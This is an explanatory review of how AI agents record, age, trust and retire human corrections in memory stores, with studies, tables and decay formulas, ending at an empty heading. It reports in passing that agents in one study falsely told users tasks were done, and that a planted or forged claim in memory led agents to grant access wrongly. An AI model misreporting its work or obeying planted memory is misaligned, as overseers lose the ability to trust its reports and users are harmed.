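# How AI agents store, age and retire human corrections

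## What a stored correction is and how it goes stale

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, such as looking up an order or answering a customer, to complete a task. Companies that deploy agents mostly leave the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged until the next release, so an agent can repeat a wrong answer after a reviewer has pointed it out. Developers therefore give many agents a memory store, which holds records outside the weights that the agent retrieves while it works. A correction is a change to an agent's answer or action that a person supplied or approved and that the system keeps for later tasks.

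Corrections describe things that change. A retailer rewrites a policy, a vendor renames a field in its software, or an operator swaps one model for another, but the stored correction stays the same. A correction is stale if it was valid when it was recorded but no longer is. Research on the problem is recent, and most of it tests agent memory in general, such as notes that agents write about their own work. Few studies follow what happens to corrections that a human checked.

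### From a reviewer's remark to a later task

For example, a retailer might sell its own goods and also take orders for outside sellers' goods, which it calls marketplace orders. In March a customer asks the retailer's support agent how long she has to return a marketplace order, and the agent answers 14 days. A reviewer reading the transcript changes this to 30 days and cites version 7 of the returns policy. The system stores the new answer with its provenance, meaning who made the correction, when, and on what evidence. On 1 September version 8 of the policy takes effect and changes the limit to 21 days, but nobody updates the stored answer.

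*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes the life of any such record in terms of three operations. Formation turns raw material, such as a tool's output or a piece of feedback, into a candidate memory. Evolution fits the candidate into the existing store by merging duplicates, settling conflicts and discarding what seems useless. Retrieval selects the records relevant to the task, and the model chooses its next action based on those records, the task and what it currently observes. In this scheme, a change in the world reaches the store only if some trace of it appears in the raw material. If version 8 never turns up in a tool output or a reviewer's remark, nothing prompts these operations to change the 30-day record.

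*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a memory store on simulated bank customers. After a failed conversation, the software gives the agent the correct sequence of actions and a comparison with what the agent did. The agent then writes one rule of the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action". For the retailer, the rule would be "WHEN a customer asks about returning a marketplace order THEN quote 30 days". A validator rejects the rule if a decisive value is missing. In later conversations, the agent searches the store before it takes any consequential action. In the bank test, corrections of this kind raised the share of conversations handled successfully from 6.4 to 17.0 per cent for Mistral Large and from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

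Those gains show that corrections help while they remain correct. The corrections came from the benchmark's answer key, so none was mistaken, and each condition ran only once. The three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. Each rule built from a correction is titled "VERIFIED RULE", and the agent may not contradict it, weaken it or add exceptions to it, apart from one permitted way of merging two similar rules. This is sensible with a perfect answer key because it stops the agent from reasoning its way out of a right answer. In the retailer example, the same protection would favour the 30-day answer in September. The agent's instructions do give the bank's documents priority over memory in any conflict, so much would depend on whether the agent opened the current policy.

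### Five ways a correction can mislead

A correction most plainly goes stale when the policy changes, as it does with version 8. But a new version does not prove that the correction no longer holds. Version 8 might have changed only the wording on gift cards, and the 30-day limit would then carry over. In *Change-Provenant Supervision*, Salas (2026) measured something close to this in a synthetic test with 80 approved records and six amendments to the rules behind them. Of the 480 pairings of an amendment with a record, 40 left the record invalid. Withdrawing every record that fell under an amended document would have affected 120 pairings, including those 40. Salas concludes that an old approval is not enough after an amendment, but that an unchanged record may stay if it passes a check against the new rules. His records were examples for training a model, not reviewers' remarks to an agent,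 and the proportions come from a constructed case.

A tool or its interface can change too. The reviewer might also have told the agent to enter the deadline in a certain field of the order system, which the vendor later renames. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on small calendar, task-list and mail services whose interfaces changed without notice. In one set-up, the documentation gave the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4, but not which end was highest. Agents with no experience of the service succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 100 per cent for agents whose earlier task had run on the current version and 23 per cent for those whose earlier task predated the change. The services accepted the outdated calls without an error, and most of the failing agents told the user that the job was done, so there was no complaint that could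 have been used to update a memory store. The agents were drawing on their own experience, which no human had approved, and the experiment did not test whether approval would make them more or less careful.

Replacing the model can make a correction unnecessary even while it remains true. A correction assumes that the agent would get the answer wrong without it. That assumption no longer holds if a new model reads the policy correctly and answers 30 days unaided. The leftover record does little harm while version 7 stands. Once version 8 is out, the record leads the new model to answer 30 days when it might otherwise have found the 21-day limit by itself.

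Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, looked for such leftovers among the rules of a repository that he maintains with coding agents. He approved every change to the rules himself, so his evidence is unusually close to human corrections. He replayed five past failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without. The model completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the old failure did not appear in either condition. Only one of the three tested the removal of a written rule and reached the situation he had written it for. In that task, the agent had once quoted a decision that a newer log entry reversed, but now it read the newest entry first without any instruction. This suggests that a rule can outlast the failure it was written for, but one rule and three runs are too few to establish it. He proposes recording with each rule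 the model version that prompted it and a date for a re-test.

Other evidence is more about the software around a model than about corrections. *Cortex* (2026) reports that, after a move from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, two of four stored items were no longer needed, while removing either of the others reduced the number of successful runs. Anthropic built periodic restarts into a coding system because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work early as its context window filled, then removed them when Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says more generally that assumptions about what Claude cannot do "grow stale as Claude gets more capable". Stored rules can still help a stronger model. When Tablan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the rules that the much weaker Mistral Large had accumulated, its success rate rose from 24.8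 to 31.4 per cent. A change of model is therefore a reason to test old corrections rather than discard them all.

A correction can also be wrong from the start. For example, version 7 may have given 30 days for the retailer's own goods and 14 for marketplace orders, and the reviewer misread the table. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a classification of agent failures drawn from 55 studies, separates bad entries like this from outdated ones. Its list of causes includes miscommunication by users, invented model output and deliberate attack, but it gives no rate for reviewers' mistakes.

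Finally, a sound and current correction can mislead when the agent uses it outside its scope, meaning the conditions under which it applies and its exceptions. For example, the agent retrieves the marketplace rule for an order of the retailer's own stock because the two questions look alike. Zhou and colleagues cite an agent meant to navigate city streets that reused a memory from a simulation-only driving task, which led to safety violations. The system can also record the wrong scope if it mistakes a one-off favour to a customer for a standing rule. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a correction store that avoids this by letting a temporary exception affect only the current task.

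Of these five, only the changes of policy, tool and model are staleness. The others need different remedies, because a time limit will not catch a reviewer's misreading on the day it enters the store, and a second reviewer in March could not have foreseen version 8. A single failure seldom reveals its cause. A complaint that "30 days was wrong" could equally come from a new policy, a misread table or an order of the wrong kind. Provenance helps here, because an investigator can use the citation of version 7 to see which document to open and which version to compare it with.

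### Decay, expiry, supersession, invalidation and re-verification

Systems differ in what they do with a correction as it ages. The five basic operations look like this on the returns example.

| Term | What happens | The 30-day correction |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Confidence or weight falls gradually as time passes without new evidence | The record ranks a little lower each week from March, although version 7 still stands |
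| Expiry | The system removes or deactivates the correction at a set time limit | The record lapses after 90 days, in June, well before version 8 |
| Supersession | A newer correction on the same matter replaces it, and the old one stays as history | In September a reviewer enters 21 days, citing version 8 |
| Invalidation | A person or the system marks it as no longer valid because of evidence, whatever its age | The release of version 8 contradicts the record, and the system withdraws it before anyone has written a replacement |
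| Re-verification | A person checks it again, or the system compares it with a current source | In June someone opens the policy, finds version 7 in force and renews the date |

Confidence is the estimated probability that a correction is valid now, within its scope. Designers often set the speed of decay with a half-life, the time it takes for confidence or weight to fall by half. With a half-life of 90 days, a weight of 1 in March falls to 0.5 in June and 0.25 in September.

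Decay and expiry are easy to implement because they depend only on elapsed time, but both can bring back an old error by dropping a correction that is still true. If the record expires in June, the agent may well go back to telling customers 14 days, because its weights haven't changed since March.

Supersession and invalidation happen only after evidence arrives, whereas in re-verification the agent spends actions looking for it. *ERRAND* (2026) models this directly. Its agent starts with a set of stored facts that stop being true at times it doesn't control, and rechecking them generally uses actions it could have spent on its task. Some checks take no extra actions because the task already leads the agent to the fact. For example, a support agent that opens the returns policy to answer a question about gift cards could also confirm the 30-day limit while it is there.

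A superseded correction is worth keeping on file, because a customer who ordered in August may still have 30 days, and in *ERRAND*'s model facts that have stopped holding can become true again. Replacing the record also may not remove its effects. *PLACEMEM* (2026) uses a case much like the retailer's, in which a support agent stores an outdated refund policy and later receives the right one. New text can replace the old sentence while summaries, links and cached computations derived from it remain elsewhere. *STALE* (2026) found that an old memory can still govern an agent's answer when the agent can also see newer evidence.

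### Forgetting for space and forgetting for truth

In the literature on agent memory, "forgetting" has two different aims: to free capacity and keep searches fast, and to stop the agent from acting on information that is no longer true. Hu and colleagues' definition covers both, since it includes removing outdated, redundant or low-value information. Their survey groups the methods by whether they measure the time since a memory was created, how often the agent retrieves it, or its importance, using a score that may combine several signals.

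Most of these measurements suit the aim of saving space. A system that deletes its least recently used record is guessing which one it is least likely to need. How recently a record was used doesn't show whether it is true. Suppose the retailer has a special rule for Christmas gifts, which customers ask about only in January. By autumn, a least-recently-used policy may have deleted that rule, though it is still valid, while the 30-day record survives version 8 because the agent retrieves it every day. Frequent use therefore protects the stale corrections that reach the most customers. Hu and colleagues give a related warning that rarely used knowledge can be essential when needed, and they note that many systems avoid deletion where storage is cheap.

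A system that forgets in order to keep its records true needs some sign that a record conflicts with the present state of things, but it does not have to erase the record. Zep, one of the memory systems in the survey, keeps a contradicted fact and marks the time it became invalid. Deletion can also remove unrelated facts. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a policy under which, whenever a new statement arrives, a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five nearest stored facts. For 13.3 per cent of the facts in the test, a later search returned no version at all, because the model had deleted them in response to new statements about other entities. The test covered stored facts in general, but a reviewer's correction could be lost the same way in any store that uses this policy.

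### What a reviewer's approval covers

The reviewer compared the answer with version 7 in March, which is good evidence about the policy at that time. But the people who write the returns policy decide how long the limit lasts, and she may not have known their plans. The probability that a correction is right today is the probability that it was right when the reviewer approved it, multiplied by the probability that it still holds if it was right then. This ignores the rare case where a later policy makes a wrong correction true. Careful reviewing raises only the first probability.

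As a hypothetical example, if reviewers are right 98% of the time and 70% of rules of this kind survive six months, confidence in a rule after six months is 0.98 × 0.70, or about 0.69. Perfect reviewers would raise it only to 0.70. A reviewer can also say how long a rule should last, for example that it ends with the January sale, but the system has to ask for that separately. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes an untested design that stores each lesson with its evidence, its scope, an owner and the events that should prompt a review, so that contrary evidence can narrow, replace or retire it.

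The 30-day correction recorded in March is still right on 31 August, when it is almost six months old, but wrong by 2 September. If the system receives every new version of the policy and checks its records against it, the correction's age adds almost no information about whether the policy has changed. If the system doesn't receive new versions, age may be the only clue it has, and how useful that clue is depends on how often rules of that kind change. Returns limits might change every year, while the spelling of a supplier's name might never change. The evidence therefore needs to show when age alone is a good reason to distrust a correction that a person has verified.

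## System papers on recording and trusting reviewers' corrections

A system can check a correction later only if someone recorded enough about it at the start. In March, the retailer's agent needs only the instruction "quote 30 days for marketplace orders", but a reviewer checking in September whether the rule still holds also needs to know where the 30 days came from, which orders it covered and who decided. Several groups published designs for such records in 2026, and some measured whether agents do better with them. This work mostly covers how well systems capture corrections and how far anyone should trust those corrections. Almost none of it follows a correction until it goes stale.

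### The fields of a correction record

For the returns example, a full record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Quote 30 days as the time limit for a return |
| Scope | Marketplace orders |
| Exceptions | Perishable goods, which customers cannot return |
| Prompting case | The March conversation in which the agent answered 14 days |
| Reason | The agent repeated the limit from version 6 of the policy |
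| Source | Returns policy, version 7, section on marketplace orders |
| Reviewer | Her name and role |
| Confidence | 0.98, the share of her past corrections that passed a second check |
| Date recorded | 12 March |
| Period of validity | From 1 January, when version 7 took effect; end unknown |

The agent reads the rule, scope and exceptions while it works, and the other fields help whoever checks the record later. A developer can test a new model on the case that prompted the correction to see whether the agent still needs it.

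Published designs keep some of these fields. *TellOnce*, the correction store for coding agents, keeps the user's requirement, its scope, conditions and exceptions, and the feedback that supports it. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework for correcting business agents. The framework records who approved a rule, when, for which cases, and the related section of the company's rulebook. Neither list includes a period of validity. Products such as GitHub's and Snowflake's have their own record formats.

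The date recorded is the day the reviewer entered the correction, while the period of validity is when the rule applies. Suppose the policy team announces version 8 early and a reviewer enters the 21-day limit on 20 August. A system that always prefers the newest record would start quoting 21 days twelve days before the limit takes effect. If she instead hears of version 8 on 10 September and the system keeps only that date, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent was right to answer 30 days on 5 September. Storing a separate start date of 1 September prevents both mistakes and lets the agent look up the limit that applied to an order from August.

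Mixing up the two dates also distorts any calculation based on age. A second reviewer might enter the 30-day limit again on 25 August. On 2 September that record is eight days old and, with a 90-day half-life, keeps about 94 per cent of its weight, even though the policy behind it has just ended after eight months in force. Reviewers usually don't know the end date when they enter a correction, so an empty end date means only that nobody has recorded one yet.

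*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports the nearest experiment on this point. Kwon wrote conversations in which a fictional employee, Alice, is first an administrator and later has only a viewer's rights. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned each conversation into stored facts, which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used to decide on Alice's requests for access. If the conversation mentioned that she had lost her rights, both products updated the fact, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. If the change happened outside the conversation, the store still described her as an administrator, and the agent wrongly granted 69 per cent of requests with mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem. The stored facts came from remarks in conversation rather than reviewed corrections, and Kwon did not test records with two dates. A period of validity would have given the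 software a place to record the end of Alice's role, but only after it received news of the change.

Software can also lose fields when it merges records. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which agents write lessons from their own runs and a model merges similar lessons into guidelines. An early version rebuilt merged guidelines from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including the count of lessons behind each one. The team now tests that merging leaves the total count unchanged. No person had reviewed these lessons, but a reviewer's name or a citation of version 7 could disappear in the same way.

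### How a remark becomes a rule

Users tell agents many things that should never become lasting rules, so *TellOnce* first filters their messages. One model call examines the user's message alone and, when in doubt, treats it as a possible correction. Another uses the recent conversation to identify what the user rejected, what she still accepts and what she wants in future. It must support this interpretation with exact quotations from her message. If the behaviour or its scope is still unclear after one more search of the session, the system creates no lasting rule.

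The system then compares an admitted correction with the rules it holds. It may keep an existing rule, revise it, replace it or add a new one. An exception stays attached to the rule it modifies. The system treats "this time" as marking a temporary exception and "from now on" as a change to the stored rule. At the retailer, an instruction to give one customer 45 days because her parcel came late would leave the 30-day record unchanged. An announcement that the limit becomes 21 days on 1 September would replace it, but the system would need to hold the new rule back until that date.

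The 30-day limit also fits this design poorly because *TellOnce* stores rules about how an agent should behave, and its instructions forbid the agent from treating them as factual evidence about a task. "Open the current returns policy before quoting a limit" would fit better, and it would have stayed valid after version 8. A reviewer can often correct either the fact or the habit that led to the error. Correcting the habit requires an extra look-up each time, but the correction usually stays valid longer.

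The developers built the system because agents often ignore corrections in their context. They collected 142 clashes between one user's corrections and a coding agent's behaviour and turned some of them into 19 test tasks with 29 checks. Across six models, agents passed 31.6 per cent of the checks without any rules and 42.5 per cent when mem0 retrieved memories of earlier corrections. Putting all the rules into the prompt as plain text raised this to 55.0 per cent. The best result, 70.1 per cent, came from rules with an explicit scope and a criterion that software checked during the task.

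In the main experiment, three simulated users corrected agents during a learning phase. The researchers then froze the store and counted how many later responses broke a user's preference. On the ClawArena benchmark with GPT-5.6 Luna, 34.7 per cent of responses did so, compared with 73.6 per cent for the best competing memory system. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 68.8 and 88.1 per cent. Task scores stayed about the same. These results are direct evidence about reusing corrections, although the users were simulated. They don't show how the system handles ageing, because no preference changed after the store was frozen. The researchers tested rule updates mainly on separate components of the system and leave users who repeatedly change their minds to future work.

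*Agent Gym* leaves the agent unchanged and uses rules to correct its output afterwards. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, and these are built from 21 operators, such as equality, text matching and numerical comparison. The matching doesn't use a language model, so the same output always matches the same rules. The correction can be a fixed edit, a model's rewrite of certain fields, or a model's continuation of a process that the agent stopped too early.

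The wording of a rule's condition affects what the rule does once it is out of date. The retailer could write "if the order is a marketplace order and the quoted limit is 14 days, change it to 30". In September, this rule would not affect an agent that had found the correct 21-day limit by itself. A rule with the condition "if the quoted limit is not 30 days" would change that agent's correct answer to 30 days.

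To add a rule, an expert describes the error in plain language and a model drafts the conditions. Ordinary code then confirms that the rule matches the case under review and runs it against a sample of other cases to find any it would unintentionally change. If there are any, the model narrows the conditions, for up to three rounds, and the expert sees a warning about any cases still affected. No rule takes effect until the expert approves it. Ripple-down rules, a much older technique for maintaining expert systems, also tie each new rule to the case that prompted it. Checking a rule against past cases can show that it is too broad, but not that the policy has changed since then.

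Omran and colleagues also say that when a rule applies so often that it points to a fault in the agent itself, developers should build the correction into the agent and retire the rule. The software doesn't automate this yet. A planned periodic review would also flag rules that have matched no case for some time. Neither step solves the problem of version 8. The review wouldn't flag the 30-day rule, because it would match cases every day, and a limit built into the agent's code can also go out of date and is harder to find there. The framework works out its compliance checks again whenever the text of the rules book changes, but Omran and colleagues describe no such trigger for the correction rules, even though each one lists the section it relates to. They report no measurements of accuracy or of how long rules last, and offer a working implementation for invoices as evidence that the design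 is practical.

### What agents gain from stored corrections

Tablan and colleagues measure most fully what corrections add. They ran each of 97 banking tasks four times, with a simulated customer and about 700 searchable policy documents. One group of agents had no memory. Another learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and after a failure could record only what to avoid. The third also received a correction after a failure. The memory store started empty and was kept across the four trials, so a lesson from the first could help in the second.

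| Model and feedback | Successful conversations | Tasks solved at least once | Newly solved tasks | Success repeated in the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | – | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdict only | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 5 of 84 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 22 of 84 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | – | 70% |
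| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 28 of 57 | 83% |

A task counts as "newly solved" only if the same model never solved it in four attempts without memory. On Mistral Large, corrections led to 22 newly solved tasks and bare verdicts led to five. This makes sense, because a verdict can steer an agent away from a failed approach but cannot supply an answer the agent has never found. The two groups' rates of successful conversations differed by 6.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.3 to 11.1).

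Corrected agents sometimes failed tasks they had already solved. After a success, the corrected Mistral agent failed the same task on the next trial 35 per cent of the time, almost as often as the agent without memory. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral solved without memory, it solved 11 with verdicts and 10 with corrections, a drop the researchers attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 solved one task in three of four attempts without memory and in none with corrections. That could also be chance, or the agent may have applied a rule written for one situation to a similar one where it didn't fit.

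The rules also helped a model that hadn't written them. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 per cent of conversations with the rules Claude Sonnet 5 had accumulated, compared with 17.0 per cent with its own. Part of that advantage came from having a full store from the first trial. Claude Sonnet 5 gained less from Mistral's store because it covered only seven of the tasks Sonnet could not solve alone, while Sonnet's store covered 49 of the tasks Mistral could not solve alone.

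All of these figures come from a company that sells the memory system, and the feedback in the experiment contained no errors. The bank's policies also stayed the same throughout, so no correction became outdated. At a real support desk, reviewers would sometimes be wrong and some of their corrections would be out of date, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what corrections of this form can add than to an estimate of what they would add there.

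*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) lets the agent manage its corrections more freely. After receiving a critique, the agent writes general advice into text files, which it can later edit to remove duplicates or settle contradictions between old and new feedback. Over 12 writing tasks of mixed types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 on average with feedback and memory and 0.52 without either. A language model gave both the critiques and the scores, using the same marking scheme, so the result shows that the agent learned to score well with this judge. A person can read the files, but nothing in the design stops the agent from removing a reviewer's correction.

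### Where confidence comes from

In the record above, confidence depends on the reviewer's past accuracy. Software often uses other signals, such as how many times agents have derived the same lesson, how firmly the stored text is worded, or whether the lesson passed an approval step. A wrong or useless correction can score well on any of these.

Jayaram and colleagues count how many separate lessons went into each guideline and call this its support. In one of their delivery methods, the agent receives all guidelines with a support of at least three on every task. One well-supported guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back shorter than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned five items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the remaining results. It had completed the same task without any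 guidelines. The team rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent would set the page limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The success rate on hard tasks then rose from 66.7 to 73.0 per cent.

Repeated derivations of a lesson are strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose a lesson starts at even odds, and agents are four times as likely to derive it if it is right as if it is wrong. Three independent derivations raise the odds to 64 to 1, a confidence of about 0.98. If all three depend on the same assumption about page size, they count as one, and the odds are 4 to 1, a confidence of 0.80. The IBM system used the same model to run the agent and to extract and merge its lessons, so shared assumptions were likely. Human corrections have the same weakness when five reviewers copy a limit from one misread table.

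A low count is also a poor reason to discard a lesson. Of DeepSeek-V3.2's 191 guidelines, 144 came from a single lesson. The model completed 79.8 per cent of the test tasks without guidelines, 82.7 per cent with a summary of 12 rules, and 89.3 per cent with all 191. The weaker gpt-oss-120b scored 55.4 per cent with about 29 selected guidelines and 51.2 per cent with its full set of 199. Jayaram and colleagues therefore keep everything in the store and choose what to show each model. No person had checked these lessons, and the team considers a signal of correctness or recency the most important missing part.

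Summarising a claim can make it sound more certain without any new evidence. Kwon gave mem0 and LangMem five differently worded casual remarks that Alice had become an administrator. Both products rewrote every remark as a plain fact, whereas a store that kept each message word for word preserved the doubt. Kwon then put different versions of the same false claim directly into the prompts of five models. A flat statement led every model to grant 81 per cent of requests wrongly, and a forged reference to the "system of record" had the same effect. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0 and 40 per cent, depending on the model, but adding "reportedly" made no difference on four of the five.

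Labelling a claim as uncertain worked less reliably than expressing the doubt in the claim itself. In a related test, a note that the clearance was unverified cut wrong grants from 77 to 18 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but changed nothing on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. A figure of 0.69 in the confidence field may therefore not make the agent any more careful if the rule beside it is firmly worded. The software would have to act on the figure, for instance by withholding the rule or rewording it as "the limit was probably 30 days; check the policy". Kwon's scenarios were small and artificial, and most of the models were older, so the direction of these results matters more than the exact rates.

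Kwon's remedy is to tell the summarising model to preserve the speaker's doubt. In one test this reduced wrong grants from 45 to 10 per cent, and agents still acted on statements the speaker had made confidently. Tablan and colleagues tell their agent nearly the opposite, that it must not soften a rule with conditions it has not verified, because "hedged rules do not survive the next conversation". Both groups observed that agents are less likely to follow a hedged rule. This is harmful when the correction is certain, as in the bank test, but useful when a reviewer is unsure and writes "I think it's 30 days now".

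*Admitted Is Not Effective* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2026) studied coding agents that worked on two open-source projects through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. After every ten pull requests, a model read the review comments and proposed changes to the agents' rules. The same language model, in another role called the "Notary", approved a proposal only if real comments supported it and it didn't contradict existing rules. This approval does not show that a rule helps. The Notary approved 55 of 89 proposals. Of the 34 it rejected, eight cited comments that did not exist.

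The researchers then ran the agents on new issues, 240 times with the original rules and 240 times with the revised ones. The agents resolved 62 issues with the original rules and 56 with the revised ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reviewers left only 0.45 comments per pull request, so the rules were based on little evidence. Most issues also came out the same way in every run, which would have hidden a modest benefit. The Notary's approvals did not predict a measurable gain, though the experiment doesn't prove that the rules were useless.

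An agent may also fail to follow a rule it has received. The researchers planted a rule requiring a comment in every changed file, and the agents followed it in 65 per cent of files. They followed a similar rule for changed functions in only 16 per cent of functions. No human approved the rules in this study, so it is indirect evidence about reviewers. But a person reading the same few comments would have no more information than the Notary had about how a rule affects later work. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues want the system to re-run the affected pull requests before it admits a rule, and to retire the rule when its effect fades. They estimate that detecting a change of 0.2 comments per pull request would take about 225 paired runs for each candidate rule. Few companies could afford that for every reviewer's remark.

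### Who may retire an approved correction

Developers disagree about whether software may withdraw something that a person approved. In the bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues, an agent whose experience conflicted with a verified rule had to leave the rule alone and save a separate note about the conflict. It also could not rate a verified rule as incorrect for being too strict, although its ratings help determine how the store ranks items. Yet the same memory system has background software that continually removes "decayed" items and reconciles conflicts without human involvement. The researchers describe no exemption for verified rules, so this software could apparently delete a rule that the agent is not allowed to change.

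*TellOnce* removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. This works well for preferences, such as short answers, because the user knows best when she has changed her mind. It works less well for the 30-day limit, which ends when the policy team changes it, whether or not the reviewer hears about it. *Agent Gym* also leaves decisions to people. An expert approves each new rule, several people must approve permanent changes to the rules book or the agent's own logic, and the planned review would send unused rules to an expert rather than delete them.

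Human control takes time that people may not spend. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a study by Chakrabarti of the instruction files that developers keep for coding agents. The files gained a net 4.9 instructions per revision, and developers rarely deleted old ones.

Jayaram and colleagues describe two other systems that let software do the pruning. In ExpeL, a model votes lessons up or down, and the system deletes any whose count reaches zero. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature keeps the most recent value when entries conflict and removes stale entries. But software that is allowed to delete rules may not do so. In the experiment by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, the model could propose deleting any rule, including the 36 that the researchers had written, yet after 40 rounds of review it had deleted none. The limit on the length of the rules was too high to force the model to choose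 between them, and the log recorded why each rule was added but not whether it had worked.

The main argument for automatic retirement is speed. When version 8 takes effect, the reviewer may be on holiday or may have left the company, and every marketplace customer hears the wrong limit until someone acts. The main argument against it is that the agent made the original mistake, and if it can overrule the reviewer, it can go back to 14 days. A rule that favours the newest statement also gives control to whoever wrote last, and Kwon found that a single planted sentence could become a stored fact that agents obeyed.

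The reviewer vouched only for version 7, which resolves part of this disagreement. Software can suspend the record when it finds version 8 in force without contradicting her. But if it concludes that version 7 actually said 14 days, that conclusion conflicts with her judgement, and a person should decide. Software can tell these cases apart only if the record includes the source and its version. Suspension is also safer than deletion because a person can reverse it. *Agent Gym*'s rules have a switch for this, which takes a rule out of use but keeps its history.

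When a correction is suspended, the agent might return to its old answer of 14 days. In Kwon's experiments, agents that had only a memory the prompt told them to distrust referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When three of the models could also consult a reliable directory of access rights, they decided every case correctly and referred none. These results suggest that suspending the retailer's 30-day record should also send the agent to the current policy, or to a person if it cannot find that policy. However, Kwon's directory was always right, and a company's documents may not be. None of these researchers compared protected rules, human-only removal and automatic pruning on the same corrections, so the case for dividing authority this way rests on argument rather than measurement.

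## Theory of fading confidence

Several memory systems lower a record's confidence or weight as it ages, in case the rule it describes has changed and the store hasn't been updated. They apply their formulas to agent memory in general rather than to corrections that a person has checked, but the mathematics is the same for both. The formulas rely on a few assumptions about how rules change, which often fail in a real store.

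### From a rate of change to a half-life

Suppose that changes to a rule arrive at a constant rate r. In any short stretch of time, the chance of a change is r multiplied by the length of that stretch, however long the rule has already stood. Divide an age t into n short steps. The rule survives all of them with probability (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rt) as the steps get shorter. If the correction was right with probability c₀ when the reviewer entered it, then

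confidence at age t = c₀ × exp(−rt)

Confidence halves each time the age grows by ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. For a rule that changes once a year on average, this half-life is about 253 days.

The derivation also requires that no news has arrived in the meantime and that the first change makes the correction permanently wrong. If the system is normally notified of some changes, the lack of a notification is mild evidence that nothing has changed, so r should count only the changes that would go unreported. A system that is promptly notified of nine changes in ten can use a tenth of the full rate.

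*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that keeps an agent running for weeks and attaches a confidence to each stored fact. Whenever the agent reads a fact, the software multiplies the fact's initial confidence by 2^(−age/half-life), without changing the stored value. This is the same exponential curve, with a default half-life of 30 days. A correction that starts at 0.95 falls to about 0.12 after 90 days.

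For 0.12 to be a true probability, the rule would have to change about once every 43 days on average, or more than eight times a year. Stock levels might change that often, but a returns limit that changes once a year would still have a probability of 0.74 after 90 days. Brady verified that confidence falls smoothly and halves on schedule, but this doesn't show how often real facts change. His deployment lasted 23 days, too short for any fact recorded in it to lose half its confidence.

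A low confidence figure doesn't give the agent an alternative answer. At 0.12, the 30-day limit may still be more likely to be right than the 14 days the agent would otherwise quote, because the reviewer has already rejected 14 days. Decay is more useful when two records conflict, because Springdrift keeps the fact with the higher confidence. Suppose a hesitant reviewer enters a new limit of 21 days at 0.80, and the older 30-day limit started at 0.98. If Springdrift compared the starting figures, it would keep the old limit. With decayed figures and a 30-day half-life, it keeps the new limit if the old record is more than about nine days old.

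### Stores that hold more than one kind of rule

A memory store usually contains rules that change at very different rates. Suppose half the corrections have a half-life of 30 days, the other half have a half-life of 1,000 days, and all were right at the start. The last column uses a single half-life of 99 days, chosen to match the mixed store at 90 days.

| Age in days | Still valid | Durable share of those still valid | Daily risk of change for those still valid | Still valid with one 99-day half-life |
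|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1.19% | 100% |
| 30 | 74% | 66% | 0.83% | 81% |
| 90 | 53% | 88% | 0.33% | 53% |
| 180 | 45% | 98% | 0.11% | 28% |
| 365 | 39% | nearly 100% | 0.07% | 8% |

The single half-life gives too much confidence in the first weeks and far too little after a year. The average risk falls with age because short-lived rules drop out and the rest are mostly durable, not because any individual rule becomes more stable. Confidence in an unchecked record still declines, to 0.53 at 90 days, because nobody knows whether the rule is short-lived or durable.

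One remedy is to give each kind of rule its own half-life, which a company can estimate from its version history. If 20 returns limits changed a total of eight times in two years, r is 0.2 a year and the half-life is about three and a half years. With only eight changes, that estimate has a wide margin of error.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a memory system with separate decay rates for different categories of personal fact. Half-lives range from 19 days for identity and relationships to four days for logistics. A fact about someone's identity keeps 0.2 per cent of its starting value after six months, so the decayed values could serve as weights for ranking memories but not as probabilities that a fact is still true.

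When a fact belongs partly to several categories, *Fortunate Recall* averages the categories' lifetimes into one rate. This is misleading when a rule belongs to one category but the designer doesn't know which. In the mixed store above, the averaged half-life would be 515 days, which implies that 89 per cent of corrections would still be valid at 90 days. The true figure is 53 per cent. The designer can avoid the error by calculating the two curves separately and then averaging them.

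Training can also erase the differences between decay rates. *CAPTURE* (2026) describes a store of user preferences with three layers, each with its own decay rate. When training set the three rates jointly, they collapsed towards a single value, and the share of genuine updates that the agent followed fell by 3.1 points.

### The Weibull curve

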